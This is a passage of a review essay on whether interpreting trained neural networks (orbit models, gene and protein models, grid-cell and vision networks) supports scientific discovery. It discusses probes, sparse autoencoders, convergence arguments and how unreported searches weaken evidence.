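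Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to Othello. They assigned random labels to boards and trained networks on 100 examples. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for the same board, and worse at giving different answers for different boards, especially if the boards allowed the same legal moves. This was surprising because editing a network's internal board had changed its predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require.

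But when the task was to say whether black or white had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The two sets of Othello results are compatible, because a network can use an internal board to choose moves without always relying on it when learning something new from a few examples.

### Recovering Newton's law with a graph network

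Three years earlier, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had recovered the law from real orbits. They used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies: the sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their model was a graph network, which treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link between two points. A small neural network f, the same for every pair, computes three numbers for each link. The model then calculates the acceleration of body i as

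aᵢ = (1/vᵢ) Σⱼ f(vᵢ, vⱼ, rᵢⱼ)

where rᵢⱼ is the displacement between bodies i and j, and vᵢ is an adjustable number that plays the part of a mass. Training adjusted f and the masses together until the accelerations matched the data. On later years that the researchers had held back, the average error was about 0.2%.

They then applied symbolic regression to the outputs of f for 500 examples, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The search tested over 100 million formulas and scored them for accuracy and simplicity. Newton's law had the highest score, and it predicted the orbits more accurately than the network they had extracted it from.

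The learned masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced f with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies with little influence on the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. This is expected, because a body's mass can be inferred only from its effect on other bodies.

The model had much of Newton's physics built in. Dividing by vᵢ applies his second law, force equals mass times acceleration. The model also made the forces within each pair equal and opposite, which is his third law, and added up the forces on each body. Using displacements instead of positions made the same rule apply everywhere in space, and random rotations of the training data encouraged the network to treat all directions alike.

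The second and third laws probably did the most work, because they ensured that the output of f was a force. The researchers knew where in the model to look, and f only had to learn how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and separation. Vafa's transformer has no component set aside for forces. Lemos and colleagues made the remaining problem easier still by using logarithms of the masses, the distance and the force. In those units Newton's law is

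log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r

which is a weighted sum, about the easiest kind of relationship for a network to learn.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their result was possible only because of such assumptions, and write that nobody can discover a theory without making some. Their method is promising for problems where scientists know the general form of a law but not its details. Their result is weaker evidence that a network can find a law when nobody knows which quantities the law should contain.

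### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest changes that would make an ordinary transformer represent the force. They first examined Vafa's trained network and found that it represented positions poorly. It stored each of the 7,000 bins as a list of numbers that started out random, so it had to learn during training which bins were neighbours. A linear probe for a bin's position had an r² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions for the planets, a network can't calculate the distances between them, let alone the forces.

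Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, and added noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors. The orbits were simpler, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. These networks predicted the orbits well, but the probe results depended on how many past positions each network could use.

| Past positions available | r² for the force | r² for the shape of the ellipse |
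|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A standard approximation for short time steps shows why:

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term depends on the acceleration a, which is proportional to the force. A network given only two positions must therefore compute something like the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it.

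The approximation also makes the score of 0.999 less impressive, because it implies that each component of the force is roughly a weighted sum of the two input positions and the correct output. A linear probe could therefore find the force in any accurate network that held all three in one layer.

The networks with 100 positions predicted future orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose the best predictor and looked inside would therefore have found Kepler's geometry, which is correct for these orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned the force law would predict better in situations unlike its training data. But without Newton's mechanics, nobody would have had a good reason to limit the network to two positions or to probe it for a force.

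Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call Vafa's network the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that researchers have to encourage the right structure during training, because they can't later extract structure the network never learned. The orbit experiments support this, since Newton's force was clearest in the models whose design favoured it.

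### Gene regulation in single cells

In biology, the product of one gene can raise or lower the activity of others, and researchers have tried to map this regulation using neural networks trained on gene activity. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements from millions of single cells. Their developers suggested mapping regulation from the networks' attention, which determines how much information passes from one gene's representation to another's. But the activity of two genes can also rise and fall together because a third gene controls both, so attention might reflect only this co-expression.

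*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared attention in Geneformer with experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time in a line of leukaemia cells. A method's score was the chance that it ranked a gene whose activity changed above one whose activity didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Attention scored 0.704, and the plain correlation between genes scored 0.703.

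Ranking genes by how much their activity normally varies, regardless of which gene the biologists had turned down, scored 0.881. Some genes probably respond to almost any disturbance. A model that combined this variation with two other simple facts about each gene scored 0.895, and adding attention did not improve the score.

Kendiukhov also switched off the 50 attention heads that best matched a database of known regulatory links, which lowered the score only from 0.704 to 0.701. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it more, to 0.697. The 50 matching heads were therefore not especially important for predicting the experimental results.

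The result varied by cell type. In a line of retinal cells, attention scored 0.748 and correlation only 0.658, so attention can contain more information than co-expression. But the normal variation of each gene scored higher than both, at 0.866. The experiments also count genes that respond indirectly, through a chain of other genes, so they are an imperfect test of whether attention shows direct regulation.

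Models of this kind also had trouble with prediction. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five networks trained on large collections of single-cell data and two other deep-learning models. When predicting what happens if experimenters boost two genes at once, all seven had larger errors than a simple method that adds the genes' separate effects. If boosting one gene raises the logarithm of a third gene's activity by 1.0, and boosting another raises it by 0.5, this method predicts that boosting both will raise it by 1.5.

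For single genes whose effects were missing from the training data, none of the models consistently did better than predicting the average response to all the other changes. The most accurate method was a linear model trained on similar experiments in another cell line. This suggests that data from experiments that change genes are more useful here than much more data from undisturbed cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four data sets, but *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as existing methods across ten. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that the large models do better on the measures used in some newer benchmarks, and considers the question unsettled. These models failed at prediction, unlike Vafa's network, which predicted orbits very well. A network that can't reliably predict the effect of changing a gene is unlikely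 to contain an accurate map of gene regulation.

### Sparse autoencoders and protein models

Networks trained on proteins have given better results. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Protein language models learn from sequences alone, usually by filling in hidden amino acids. Yet according to the review *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of the strongest attention links in such models connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance.

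Individual hidden units are harder to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction shared among many units. Sparse autoencoders, which Poupart used on Leela, try to recover these directions. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's list of activations x as

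x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where b is a constant list, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative. Training minimizes

‖x − (b + Σ fᵢdᵢ)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

As in Olshausen and Field's algorithm, the two terms penalize errors in rebuilding x and the use of many features.

Suppose a layer has two units and three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither unit represents a single concept. The activations (1, 0) could come from the first feature alone, with a strength of 1, or from all three, with strengths of 2, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty favours the first description because its total strength is 1, while the second's is 4.

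Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of the protein language model ESM-2, which has 320 activations per layer. Each autoencoder had 10,240 features. To interpret them, Simon and Zou compared where each feature was active with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that human experts have reviewed. The annotations mark, for example, where a protein binds a metal. A feature counted as matching an annotation if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

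In the best layer, 2,548 features matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 of the original units. The gap is smaller as a share of the total, about 25% of the features and 14% of the units, because the autoencoder has 32 times as many features as there are units. But the features also covered 143 different concepts, compared with only 15 for the units.

The scoring was lenient about long protein regions, because a feature received full credit for finding a region if it was active on even one amino acid there. One feature was active at only two positions in a type of region hundreds of amino acids long. It was active on 1.1% of the amino acids in those regions but received full credit for finding the regions.

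A control makes it unlikely that this leniency produced the matches. Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a biological annotation, although hundreds each matched a single kind of amino acid, which is already in the input. The features that matched biological annotations therefore depended on what ESM-2 had learned.

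Simon and Zou also showed that ESM-2 uses some of the features. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features were active on this pattern. Increasing any of them at one glycine made the network more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features that responded to glycine in general affected predictions only at the position the researchers changed. This is good causal evidence, though only for a very simple pattern.

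### From missing labels to new structure

Some of the features' apparent errors were missing labels in Swiss-Prot. One feature was active on a particular amino acid in a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in InterPro, another database, which listed a Nudix motif for it. They confirmed a missing label for a family of protein-cutting enzymes in a similar way.

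These checks show that the features can help complete a database, but the missing facts were already recorded elsewhere. Simon and Zou also used another feature to suggest where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. They inferred the sites from one protein with known binding sites, and they say these suggestions still need validation.

Fewer than 20% of the features across all layers matched Swiss-Prot, so the rest could include something new. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short functional patterns had only about 350 entries in 2025. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) propose using such features to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms.

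Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions of 1,200 features and use them to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation between the predicted and actual activations was 0.72. But a description can predict activations this well without identifying anything biologically important. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a review, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) argue that a discovery requires people both to understand part of the model and to relate it to existing scientific knowledge.

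*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* provides the best laboratory evidence for such protein features. It compares the features with results from deep mutational scanning, in which experimenters make many altered versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on unaltered proteins, without these measurements. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a feature, the more function the protein lost in the laboratory.

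This is stronger evidence than a match with a database, because the experimenters measured the damage independently of the model. But the researchers had selected features that matched known annotations, such as the site where an enzyme binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. Their result therefore supports the biological relevance of known structure but does not reveal a new kind.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines a protein model trained to predict the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, unfold. Some of the model's features associated with high temperatures marked chemical bonds already known to stabilize nanobodies. Others marked amino acids that researchers had not previously linked to stability. The paper describes these as candidates, and confirming them would require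 changing the amino acids and measuring whether the nanobodies unfold at a lower temperature. The high-low frequency detectors have better support as a discovery because researchers later found a counterpart in mice.

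## What a match between a model and the world supports

Many claims about networks and brains rest on the same argument:

- Training a network on task T produces structure S.
- The brain also has S.
- Therefore, S in the brain serves T.

For grid cells, T is position tracking and S is the hexagonal lattice. The argument's conclusion can be false even when both premises are true.

Several tasks can produce the same structure, so finding that structure in the brain doesn't reveal which task it serves there. Oriented filters develop in networks that describe images sparsely and in networks that label them. Hexagonal maps have developed in networks that track position and in one that encoded position without tracking it. A single task can also have several solutions. Networks have tracked position with hexagonal, square and striped maps, and many had no lattice at all. So even if the brain does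 track position, a network that does the same might work quite differently. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrated both problems on a 2022 conference poster, adding that training on the right task may still not give the brain's solution unless modellers build in enough other constraints.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote out this kind of reasoning in formal logic. They accept that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. They object to inferring from the correlation that the model does what people do, a mistake known as affirming the consequent. Their example is a pair of clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one contains cogs and the other a microchip. Taking the digital clock apart would reveal nothing about the cogs in the other one.

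They also point out that researchers treat failures differently from successes. Tiny changes to a picture can make a network label a panda as a gibbon, a mistake no person would make. Researchers rarely conclude from this that the network is unlike human vision, and usually propose changing its training or design instead. But if only good matches count as evidence, no result can refute the claim that the network is like human vision.

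Guest and Martin show that a match can't prove the conclusion. It can still be evidence, as a wet street is evidence of rain, and they say themselves that they don't recommend using deductive rules for inductive problems. The strength of the evidence follows from a standard formula:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the claim is true) / P(match if the claim is false)

Suppose a match is certain if the claim is true. If a match would also happen half the time when the claim is false, finding one raises even odds on the claim to only 2 to 1. If it would happen one time in 100 when the claim is false, finding one raises them to 100 to 1. Much of the dispute is about how likely a match is when the claim is false.

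### Why hard tasks might have few solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that the variety of possible solutions to a task shrinks as the task gets harder, which they call the contravariance principle. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. If evolution and computer scientists both solve the harder task, their solutions are more likely to be alike, just as several lineages of swimming animals have evolved similar fins.

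They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Task A therefore can't have more solutions than B, and they acknowledge that this principle is a tautology. But having fewer solutions doesn't mean that those solutions are more alike. Suppose ten designs, numbered by how much they differ from the first, all solve B. If only designs 1 and 10 solve A, the harder task leaves the first design and the one least like it. Experiments are needed to find out whether hard tasks usually leave similar solutions.

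Cao and Yamins take their main evidence from vision. They compare predicting the responses of visual neurons to Watson and Crick's work on DNA, where a structure very different from the double helix would probably not have produced the same X-ray pattern. In the vision studies, the matching layer of a trained network predicted neurons' responses better than several controls did, including untrained networks, shallower networks, the wrong layers and even neurons from other brain areas. Models that were given the correct category of each object also did worse, which suggests that how the network computes the category from the image matters, not only the category itself.

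Cao and Yamins accept that the argument has limits. A brain structure may persist because a distant ancestor happened to have it, or because an animal's development makes the alternatives hard to reach. In those cases they don't expect a network trained on the task to be very informative about the brain.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned part of the principle into theorems about pairs of networks. They call two layers weakly aligned if weighted sums of one layer's activations, plus constants, reproduce the other's. Strong alignment means that individual units match. In many networks each unit passes its total through a rectifier, which puts a kink in its response at zero. Weighted sums can't move or remove a kink. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the rectifiers, the kinks that affect the next layer must coincide, and the units that produce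 them must match. This gives

share of matching units ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that the task forces the layer to use. If a task requires 300 of 400 units, at least 75% of them have a match. If it requires only 40, the theorem guarantees just 10%. Another theorem concerns networks without redundant units. If two of these agree in their final layer, then apart from rare exceptions they must also agree in the earlier ones.

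Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for hard tasks. This conclusion depends on brains and networks having little redundancy and on learning not leading them to the exceptions. The paper leaves both conditions for future work. The theorem about earlier layers also assumes agreement in the final layer, which makes it hard to apply to grid cells because nobody knows what the brain's equivalent of the readout target is. Yamins and Nayebi also note that untrained networks often predict neurons' responses well above chance, so some of the match comes from a network's design rather than its task.

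### Whether trained networks converge on one solution

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the principle on 3,400 recurrent networks. They trained 50 networks from different random weights for each of four tasks, including path integration. They then made the tasks harder, for example by moving path integration from two dimensions to three. On every task, the networks' activity changed over time in more similar ways when the task was harder, as Cao and Yamins would expect. The weights became less similar, so networks can do a task in similar ways even when their connections differ.

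The support is only partial. When Huang and colleagues compared the arrangement of the activity patterns instead of their changes over time, task difficulty did not have the same effect. Rate maps describe this arrangement, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether harder tasks would produce more similar maps. Larger networks were also more alike, whereas Cao and Yamins had suggested that making a network smaller would constrain it more. The experiment also compared the networks only with one another, and networks can be alike because they share a design and a training method, yet still differ from the brain.

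*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) makes this concern more serious. It describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalizes each for activity that can be predicted from the earlier ones. On standard neuroscience tasks, this produced solutions that ordinary training doesn't usually find. These networks kept track of information differently, and some did better under difficult new conditions. Ordinary networks may therefore resemble one another because gradient descent tends to find certain solutions, even when the task allows others. Cao and Yamins could reply that these tasks are too easy to test their principle.

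Even ordinary training doesn't always lead to the same solution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions in networks with identical settings. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures in networks trained on one task with one loss, but in most runs the units behind one of the rhythms stayed relatively independent of the rest. Only repeated training could show that this feature was stable and not an accident of a single run.

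Biological constraints can narrow the choice between representations that serve a task equally well. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few simple constraints, such as nonnegative firing and limited energy, are enough for models to predict the tuning of single neurons. For example, a network could replace two units with activities a and b with units whose activities are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, adjust its output weights and perform exactly as before. If activities can't be negative, this replacement fails whenever b is larger than a. The constraint rules out many such mixtures, so the remaining units are easier to compare with neurons. This is a more modest kind of convergence, because it depends on the constraints as well as the task.

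### Good predictions from a different mechanism

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues dispute the evidence from vision. Most comparisons between networks and the brain use large, varied sets of pictures and give each network one overall score. In such pictures, objects of the same kind often share both shape and texture, so a network that relies on texture could predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. Comparing photographs with line drawings would help separate the effects of shape and texture. One experiment in Brain-Score, a popular set of tests for such networks, made this comparison, but Brain-Score averages the results over all conditions.

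Bowers and colleagues conclude that these networks explain almost none of the findings of psychological research on vision. They also question whether the visual system evolved mainly to classify objects, which is the task T in this version of the argument. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, found that the mismatch with human strategies is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. This is a problem for a simple convergence argument, because better solutions to the same task should become more alike. A defender can reply that labelling photographs isn't quite the task that vision evolved for. But if defenders redefine the task after every mismatch, no mismatch can count against the convergence argument.

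A high score may also reflect a general property of the network. Schaeffer and colleagues note in their poster that three laboratories, studying different brain regions and species, found that networks whose activity varied in more dimensions gave better predictions. Extra dimensions give the fitting procedure more ways to match the brain data. Yamins and Nayebi reply that dimensionality alone wouldn't explain why early layers tend to match early visual areas and later layers later ones. This is a good reply for networks that show that order, but some of the networks described earlier didn't.

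The evidence for convergence is strongest where different methods repeatedly produce the same structure, as with oriented filters in early vision. The critics have the better case on object recognition as a whole, where models make good predictions despite large differences in behaviour. They also have the better case against the claim that tracking position is enough to produce grid cells, because most of the 11,000 networks in the sweep tracked position without them. That result doesn't really conflict with the contravariance principle, since tracking one point in a small, empty room is an easy task and should have many solutions. Grids emerged more convincingly in theories that also required a few neurons to distinguish many places, which is harder.

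### How an unreported search weakens a match

The formula for the odds also shows why the number of networks researchers tried matters. Suppose the claim is that a task naturally produces some pattern. If the claim is true, half of all reasonable settings will show the pattern. If it is false, each setting still has a 1% chance of showing it for irrelevant reasons, such as an unusual readout target.

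A team that chooses one setting in advance and finds the pattern has good evidence. The pattern was 50 times as likely if the claim is true, so even odds become 50 to 1, or a probability of 98%. Another team tries 200 settings and reports only the network that worked. If the claim is false, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. If the claim is true, a success is practically certain. The ratio is now 1/0.87, or about 1.15, and a probability of 50% rises only to 54%. A reader who doesn't know about the search will treat the second result as if it were as strong as the first.

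Reporting the failures restores the lost information. If 100 of the 200 settings show the pattern, chance is not a serious explanation. Two is the number to expect if the claim is false. Ten would be harder to interpret. Chance alone would produce that many only about once in 25,000 searches, so something is causing the pattern, but it isn't the task in general. If all ten networks share a readout target, the researchers have probably found the cause, and they can see this because they have the list of failures.

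The calculation assumes that the settings are independent. Neighbouring settings often succeed or fail together, and if 200 of them amount to only 20 independent attempts, the chance of an accidental success falls to 18%. But a search can involve many more comparisons than trained networks. Comparing 10,240 features of a protein model with 433 annotations involves more than four million pairs. The control with shuffled weights was so important because it went through the same search, which found no biological matches.

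Searching for a network that shows a known pattern can be a good way to find a hypothesis. But the researchers then need to keep the settings fixed and test something they didn't use in the search.

### Checking an instrument on known cases

Rediscovery is also a way to check the method. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) says that neuroscience needs to turn large AI models into "theory-bearing scientific instruments". An astronomer can test a new telescope on the Moon, whose craters are familiar. If the craters look right, an unfamiliar smudge elsewhere in the sky deserves more attention. Similarly, finding check and king safety inside AlphaZero gives some reason to trust related methods when they pick out a concept without a name.

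The comparison with a telescope is weak in several ways. Physicists understand a telescope's optics well, and the optics work the same way for familiar and unfamiliar objects. Researchers have no comparable theory of which concepts a probe or a sparse autoencoder will miss. Familiar concepts may be the easiest to find, because they are common in the training data or because a weighted sum can express them. Researchers can also keep adjusting a method until it finds the answer they expect, but when they look for an unknown structure, they have no expected answer to check the method against.

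Known cases also show how often a method misses real structures, but not how often it flags meaningless patterns as real. Suppose a method detects 90% of real structures but also flags 5% of meaningless patterns. If researchers apply it to 1,000 unfamiliar patterns, of which only 10 are real, it will flag 9 of the real ones and about 50 of the others, so only about 15% of the patterns it flags will be real.

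A proper calibration therefore needs cases where the structure is absent, such as shuffled networks or smoothed noise. It should also include conditions unlike those in which the method first succeeded. Gambhir and colleagues make a similar recommendation for networks that physicists use as fast substitutes for slow simulations. They say researchers should check these networks in limiting cases to learn where they stop being valid. Good performance isn't a calibration by itself, since a network in the orbit tests predicted the planets' positions extremely well without using Newton's law.

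### From the model to the world

Hu and colleagues distinguish discoveries about a network from discoveries about the world. Working out how a network computes its answer can be a real discovery about the network. It becomes a discovery about brains or proteins only with independent evidence, because the network's computation may differ from the process that produced its data.

They propose five principles for the first stage and warn that every conclusion depends on how researchers measure. One principle is to treat the choice of what to study, such as single units or whole patterns of activity, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, experimenters could still read task information from the population of neurons after excluding those that were individually selective. Another principle is to check whether the system uses the information that researchers can read from it.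 Many places in people's visual areas contain information about an object's category, but only some of that information predicts how people categorize the object.

The results of interventions also need interpreting. When experimenters suddenly silenced one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song immediately got worse. After permanent damage to the region, the song recovered. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions, so experimenters couldn't tell from its effect what the silenced region normally does. Hu and colleagues therefore treat whether a part matters and what it does as separate questions.

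The other two principles concern how the parts work together and what remains the same elsewhere. In mice preparing to move, activity in one half of a motor area recovered after experimenters briefly silenced that half. When they silenced both halves, activity did not recover by the end of the delay before movement. Each half can apparently restore the other, which silencing only one half would not have shown. As for what remains the same, sparse autoencoders trained from different starting weights can differ in their individual features, even when the features as a group cover much the same directions. A discovery claimed from one feature should therefore still hold after the autoencoder is retrained.

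Posner and colleagues make a more basic objection, that "interpretability research is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". They illustrate the difference between prediction and explanation with a flagpole. Given the angle of the sun, anyone can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. But the height explains the shadow's length, not the other way around. A network could therefore contain the correct formula and still provide no evidence about which quantity causes the other. As a remedy, they propose encouraging reusable mechanisms during training.

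Their objection is right about the final step, which Hu and colleagues agree needs evidence from outside the model. It is less convincing as a reason not to look inside ordinary networks. Researchers found high-low frequency detectors in a standard image classifier, and others later found similar neurons in mice. The proposed remedy of building in more structure also makes it harder to tell what the model learned from the data. A graph network recovered Newton's law partly because its designers had built in much of Newton's physics, and grids formed most readily in networks whose training targets favoured them.

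### Tests that raise confidence

Bowers and colleagues recommend severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. Such a test makes the bottom probability in the odds formula small. A noise baseline estimates that probability by measuring how often something without the structure matches equally well. The noise has to share the uninteresting properties of the real data, such as the smoothness of rate maps.

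The structure may instead come from a choice the modeller made, which researchers can test by varying the settings. Repeating the training with new random starting weights isn't enough, because a biased target will produce the same bias every time. Researchers also have to change the target, the type of network and the training method, and remove the supposed cause to see whether the structure disappears.

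Interventions are most useful when competing explanations predict different kinds of damage. The ablations of grid-like units were informative because the researchers measured how the position error changed during a walk, not just whether performance fell. A small effect is harder to interpret because later parts of a network can partly compensate for the loss, according to evidence cited by Hu and colleagues.

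Making a prediction before the observation protects against finding a match just by searching for one, but only if the prediction is specific. For a new kind of neuron, researchers would have to name the animal and the brain area and say how close a resemblance would count as a match. They can no longer predict the hexagonal lattice, which is already known, but they can predict details that nobody has measured. They would then check the prediction outside the model by recording from animals, altering proteins or testing players on new positions, depending on the claim.

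Several tests together can provide very strong evidence if no single flaw could make them all succeed. Three independent tests that each multiply the odds by 5 turn even odds into 125 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. If the tests share a flaw, all three may provide little more evidence than one, which would raise the probability only to 83%. For example, two programs that learned by self-play can misjudge the same position, and two networks with the same readout target can develop the same misleading grids. An experiment on an animal can also go wrong, but rarely for the same reasons.
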